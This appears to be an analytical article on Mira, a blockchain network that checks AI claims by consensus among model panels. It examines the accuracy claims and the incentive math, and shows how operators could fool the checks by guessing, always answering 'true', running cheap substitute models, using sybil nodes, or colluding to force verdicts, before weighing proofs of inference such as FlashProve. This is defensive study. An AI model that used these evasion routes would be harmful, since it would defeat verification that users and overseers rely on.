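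Manrique and colleagues recommend retrieval for legal questions too, but they note that commercial legal research tools in the United States that use it still gave wrong answers 17–33% of the time. Retrieval can also introduce a shared error if every verifier reads the same mistaken page. Retrieval should help most with recent events, where models without sources can only guess.

Some overlap will remain in any of these panels. To measure it, a customer would have to run the panel on claims that people have already checked and count the unanimous errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend such a trusted sample for any panel of models. Without one, the network has no way to distinguish a correct minority from a careless one, which becomes a problem once it starts to penalize disagreement.

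### From one claim to a whole text

Readers usually want to know whether a whole article is correct, and an article contains many claims. If each approved claim has a 95.6% chance of being true and the errors are independent, all ten claims in a short text are true about 64% of the time (0.956^10). With twenty claims, it is 41%. The ends of Naik's confidence interval give a range of 20% to 89% for ten claims. For a 95% chance that all ten are true, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being true. This calculation doesn't account for any context lost when the text is split into claims.

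Errors within a text are probably not independent. A writer who misunderstands a drug, for example, will get several claims about it wrong. When errors cluster in fewer texts, more texts have none, so 64% is probably a low estimate of the share of texts without errors. Clustering could raise that share to at most 95.6%.

Withheld claims also add up. Naik's three-model rule approved 75% of correct questions. At that rate, again assuming independence, a ten-claim text with no errors would get all ten approved only about 6% of the time. On average, two or three of its claims would not be approved. The customer would then have to check them by hand, delete them, or lower the threshold and accept more errors.

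### The advertised accuracy figures

Publicity for Mira gives higher or rounder numbers than Naik's paper. In May 2025 ChainCatcher, citing Messari, reported that Mira raises the factual accuracy of AI output in fields such as finance and education from 70% to 96%. It also cited "team data" for a 90% cut in hallucinations. That month, io.net wrote in *Trustless AI* that Mira had reached 97–98% accuracy "for dozens of clients".

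Neither ChainCatcher nor io.net describes the claims in the test, who decided which were true, or how many the system withheld. No published method for either figure has turned up. Readers can't tell much from a high figure without knowing the share of claims withheld, because a panel can get close to 100% by approving only the easiest claims.

The rise from 70% to 96% is close to Naik's 73.1% to 95.6%, so it may be his result, rounded and applied to fields he didn't test. If so, "accuracy" is the wrong word for it. Naik's system approved 43 correct questions and withheld 19 wrong ones, so it made the right decision on 62 of the 78, an accuracy of 79%.

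*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) and a paper by Patel and colleagues both quote Naik's figures for the rise in precision, to 93.9% and 95.6%. Neither paper repeats the experiment or mentions in its summary that the three-model rule withheld 42% of the questions.

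## Do staking and slashing make honest checking pay?

Mira's operators earn fees for answering multiple-choice questions, and each answer is a single letter. Running a large model costs money, so an operator can raise its profit by submitting a letter without running one.

Mira combines proof of work with proof of stake, and the "work" is inference, which means running an AI model on a question. A solved Bitcoin puzzle shows that a node did the work, but a multiple-choice answer such as "B" doesn't, because a lazy verifier, an operator that answers without running a suitable model, can send it as easily as an honest one. Inference alone therefore can't secure the network, so Mira has to rely on the threat of slashing, which means taking part or all of an operator's stake.

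### Can the network spot a guesser?

An operator who picks at random among *k* options gets *n* questions in a row right with probability (1/*k*)^*n*. That is one in two for a single yes/no question, and one in 1,024 for ten yes/no questions or five questions with four options each. Binance uses the four-option case to argue that guessing is easy to detect.

Detection is harder than this suggests because honest operators sometimes miss too. An operator who matches the consensus on 90% of claims has only a 35% chance of matching ten in a row, so slashing anyone who missed even one of ten would punish about two-thirds of such operators. The network needs a longer record and a lower required match rate. With a minimum of 75 matches in 100 yes/no claims, fewer than one coin-flipper in a million would pass, and fewer than one of these honest operators in 100,000 would fail.

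Published accounts give no such rule, and they differ on what triggers a penalty. Binance writes that "deviations trigger slashing penalties", which could mean that one deviation is enough. CoinDesk says only operators who "consistently deviate" risk a penalty, which is much safer for honest operators. Binance also mentions comparing operators' answers to find collusion. Similar answers are weak evidence of collusion, since honest models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

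Each of the three planned rollout stages has a different defense against dishonest checking. In the first, operators are vetted and could lose a business relationship as well as their stake. In the second, copies of the same model should nearly always give the same answer, so a mismatch suggests a lazy operator rather than a hard claim. In the third, random assignment makes it hard for operators to arrange to judge the same claim.

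The copies in the middle stage repeat each other's errors and also create a new shortcut. Someone who runs three nodes under different names can run the model once and submit the answer three times. The answers will match, as answers from honest copies should, so the network will pay for three runs.

### When does honesty pay?

Whether the incentives work depends on numbers such as the fee per claim, the minimum stake, how many misses lead to slashing, and how much of the stake an operator then loses. Binance, CoinDesk and blocmates give none of these figures in their descriptions of Mira. Binance says that the project has set aside tokens for node rewards, to be released gradually until after December 2030, and that token holders vote on how fast new tokens enter circulation.

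A simplified model shows what the missing numbers would have to achieve. It does not come from Mira, and its prices are only illustrative. Suppose an operator earns a reward *R* for matching the consensus and faces an expected penalty *L* for missing it. Running the model costs *c*. An honest operator matches with probability *p*, and one who takes a shortcut matches with probability *q* at no cost. Their average profits per claim are:

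- honest: *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*
- shortcut: *qR* − (1 − *q*)*L*

Honest checking pays more than the shortcut if (*p* − *q*)(*R* + *L*) > *c*, and it is profitable if *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. The first condition sets a minimum for the penalty *L*, and the second sets a maximum, because honest operators also miss sometimes and will leave if each miss costs too much.

Let *p* be 0.9, *R* 2 cents and *c* 1 cent. Against a coin-flipper on yes/no claims (*q* = 0.5), any expected penalty between 0.5 and 8 cents makes honest checking pay. That range is wide enough that a network could set a penalty within it without knowing its operators' costs very precisely.

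But a cheating operator can do better than flipping a coin. If 80% of verdicts are "true", an operator who always answers "true" matches 80% of the time. Honest checking then beats this shortcut only if *L* is above 8 cents, and is profitable only if *L* is below 8 cents, so no penalty satisfies both conditions. The operator who always answers "true" would also meet the threshold of 75 matches in 100 about 91% of the time.

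A higher reward reopens the range. Combining the two conditions, a workable penalty exists only if

*R* > *c*(1 − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)

which comes to 2 cents here. At 3 cents, penalties between 7 and 17 cents work. A more tempting shortcut is to run a small, cheap model instead of a good one. The last two rows of the table assume a small model that costs 0.1 cent per claim and matches the consensus 85% of the time.

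| Shortcut | Match rate | Reward | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 50% | 2 cents | 0.5 to 8 cents |
| Always answer "true" | 80% | 2 cents | None |
| Always answer "true" | 80% | 3 cents | 7 to 17 cents |
| Run a small model | 85% | 2 cents | None |
| Run a small model | 85% | 3 cents | 15 to 17 cents |

The network could also make "true" a worse guess by adding false claims. Adding 60 for every 100 real claims would lower the share of true claims to half and restore the original range of 0.5 to 8 cents, but the network would have to pay for 60% more answers. Multiple-choice questions have the same effect for less money if the options are in random order and don't reveal which one came from the customer's text. Neither change affects the small model, which reads the question instead of guessing.

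*L* is an average, so it can be small even when the stake is large. A penalty of 5 cents per miss might be a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $100. The dollar value of *L* also moves with the price of the token. Suppose *R* is 3 cents and *L* is 12 cents, both paid in MIRA, and the token's price halves while electricity and hardware costs stay the same. Honest operators would then lose a quarter of a cent on every claim and have a reason to leave. An undated CoinDesk page lists MIRA at about 3 cents, with the circulating tokens worth $11.3 million in total.

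### What agreement cannot detect

The calculation above assumes that the other operators are honest. If they all answer "true" to every claim, they always match the consensus and earn the full reward at no cost. An operator who joins them and runs a good model will answer "false" on about a quarter of claims, and disagree with the consensus each time. With a reward of 2 cents and a penalty of 5, that operator loses about 0.8 cents per claim while the others earn 2.

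Under Mira's payments, honest verification is at best an equilibrium, meaning that it pays as long as most other operators are honest. Binance calls it "the dominant strategy", but that term means the best choice whatever everyone else does. Universal laziness is another equilibrium, and it is more profitable for operators. They could reach it without conspiring, because "true" is an obvious default answer and any popular, cheap model would work as well.

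Paying for agreement also penalizes an operator who is right when most others are wrong. Suppose the consensus is right on 92% of yes/no claims, and an operator with a specialist model is right on 99%, with errors independent of the consensus. The specialist matches the consensus only about 91% of the time, while an operator with the same popular model as everyone else might match it 97% of the time. At the same reward and penalty as before, the specialist earns about 1.4 cents per claim before costs and the other operator about 1.8, even though the specialist's model is more accurate and probably costs more to run.

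Mira's rewards push operators toward predicting the majority's answer. CoinDesk describes them as pushing operators toward "accurate, efficient verification", but that is the same thing only while the majority is right. For an operator who wants to predict the majority, the best way to do that is to run the same model as the majority. This is a serious problem because the design needs different models to catch one another's errors.

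Binance's overview ties rewards to reaching consensus but doesn't mention whether operators are paid for claims that get no verdict. In Naik's experiment, the three models chose different letters on up to 14 of the 78 questions. Paying nothing for claims without a verdict would give operators another reason to avoid unusual models, but paying the usual fee could let two colluding operators collect it by disagreeing on purpose.

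### Peer prediction and random re-checking

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to pay for honest answers that nobody can check. One family of methods, peer prediction, scores an operator by how well its answers predict another operator's. A simple version pays when two operators' answers to the same claim agree and deducts when their answers to different claims agree, since those matches must come from habit or chance.

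Suppose 80% of claims are true and honest operators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest operators then agree 82% of the time when the network compares their answers to the same claim, and about 62% of the time when it compares their answers to different claims, a difference of 20 percentage points. An operator who always answers "true" agrees with an honest one 74% of the time in both comparisons, so the difference is zero and the operator earns nothing. An honest operator earns on average about 20% of the full payment for a match, so that payment would have to be about 5 cents to cover an inference cost of 1 cent.

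The method therefore deters operators from giving the same answer to every claim, which no penalty could do at a reward of 2 cents. It does not deter them from using a shared shortcut whose answers vary with the question. If every operator runs the same cheap model, their answers to the same claim always match. If that model answers "true" 74% of the time, their answers to different claims match 62% of the time. The difference is 38 points, nearly twice what honest and independent checking earns. Peer prediction works only if operators' errors are mostly independent and they have no cheap common signal to coordinate on, and language models fit those assumptions badly.

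In Proof of Sampling, a scheme for networks that sell computing, one operator does the calculation. With probability *r*, the network picks others at random to repeat it, and an operator whose result doesn't match loses part of its stake. If a check always catches a faked result, honesty pays better when *r*(*R* + *L*) > *c*. At the earlier prices, the penalty must exceed 8 cents if the network re-checks one answer in ten, and 98 cents if it re-checks one in a hundred.

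Harsh penalties are workable when two operators run the same calculation, because an honest operator should almost never incur them. A mismatch there is much stronger evidence of cheating than in Mira's consensus, where it may only mean that two models disagree. This possibility limits how harsh Mira's penalties can be.

Re-checking depends on the calculation being repeatable, so the checker has to run the same model with the same settings. Small rounding differences between chips can still occasionally change an answer. The checkers must also be honest and not collude with the operator. Mira's stage of duplicated models comes close to this arrangement. Like that stage, re-checking shows only that an operator ran the model, so a model that marks a false claim as true will pass every time.

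### How much collusion can the network withstand?

With small random panels, attackers who hold a minority of the stake can sometimes win a vote. Binance says random assignment makes collusion "prohibitively expensive" because attackers would need a majority of the stake, which would be roughly true if every operator voted on every claim.

The table assumes that an attacker controls a third of a large pool of operators and that the network fills each panel seat at random. It shows how often the attacker can force a false verdict and how often it can block a verdict that all honest operators agree on. The last row uses the rule that ChainCatcher reports, which requires more than two-thirds to agree.

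| Consensus threshold | Attacker can force a verdict | Attacker can block a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Three of three | 3.7% | 70.4% |
| Seven of ten | 2.0% | 44.1% |

Requiring unanimity makes false approvals rarer but lets one hostile operator block a verdict. A larger panel reduces both risks compared with a unanimous panel of three, but it costs more than three times as much.

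An attacker who is also the customer can submit the same false claim repeatedly. If each attempt has a 3.7% chance of drawing a panel the attacker fully controls, the chance of drawing at least one in 19 attempts is just over half. At 2 cents per answer, those attempts would cost $1.14. The attacker's operators can compare assignments privately and answer honestly whenever they don't hold all three seats. They would then rarely miss the consensus, so slashing for repeated deviation would not catch them. The network could refuse to judge the same claim twice, but the attacker could reword it.

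Honest customers are safer, since the attacker gets only one try at each of their claims. Blocking a claim is also easier to detect than approving one, because the attacker's operators have to disagree with honest operators to do it.

### Can an operator prove that it ran the model?

A cryptographic proof can show that an operator did the work, without anyone comparing its answer to other operators' answers. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which is much like what a lazy verifier in Mira's network would do.

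The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes one set of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). For each reply, the provider produces a proof that those weights generated it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered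 you* (Constantin, 2026). At its reported speed, FlashProve can prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

Proving still takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. If the 1-cent inference cost in the earlier example were all chip time, a proof would cost about 72 cents, and three proofs for one claim would cost more than $2.

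Speed also depends on proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests, which takes almost four minutes, and 17 tokens per second for one request at a time. Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, which is plenty for a short claim and its options but not for a claim with several pages of retrieved evidence.

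A network could wait for operators to answer and then require proofs for only a random 1% of claims, because FlashProve can generate proofs after the model has replied. At the prices above, that would add about 0.7 cents per claim. An operator who faked every answer would save about 1.7 cents per claim, so a penalty of more than $1.72 for each missing proof would remove the gain. Honest operators could always produce the proof, and would no longer have to fear being in the minority.

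This would stop operators from passing off a small model as a large one. It would also limit collusion, because operators could not change a model's answer if the network fixed the model, the question and the settings. But the network would have to approve the models. Otherwise, an attacker could commit to a model trained to approve certain false claims and give a valid proof of having run it. Operators who use GPT or Claude through an API do not have the weights, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to supply the proofs.

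FlashProve also needs more scrutiny. The team proved FlashProve's main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

Even a perfect version of FlashProve would prove only where an answer came from, not that the answer is correct. For example, it could prove that Llama rated a drug safe to take with alcohol when the drug is not.

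### The network since its launch

According to IQ.wiki, Mira's full network, or mainnet, opened around September 26, 2025, with a staking portal and a block explorer (a website for viewing a blockchain's contents). Binance's roadmap listed plans to add operators in the last quarter of 2025, using software called Mira Node Client, and more in the second quarter of 2026. These plans don't show how many operators joined or which of the three stages the network has reached.

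Some descriptions also don't clearly distinguish operators from models. In May 2025, before the full network opened, blocmates wrote that GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 "act as trustless verification nodes" in Klok, a chat app built on Mira. That description would also fit one company querying all three models, in which case no independent operator would have a stake to lose. The same month, io.net's *Trustless AI* referred to "independent validator nodes" but did not name any.

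IQ.wiki lists "node delegators" among the people who received free tokens at the launch. In staking networks, a delegator usually puts up money for a node that someone else runs. If Mira's delegators bear the losses from slashing, an operator caught skipping the model run would lose the delegators' money rather than their own. The operator would mainly risk losing future delegators, which is a deterrent only if delegators can see how each node performs.

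Neither IQ.wiki nor Binance reports a case of slashing, though Binance could hardly have done so because it wrote its overview before trading in the token opened. If Mira slashes stakes on its blockchain, the block explorer should show each penalty, and outsiders could compare the number of penalties with the number of claims the network has judged.
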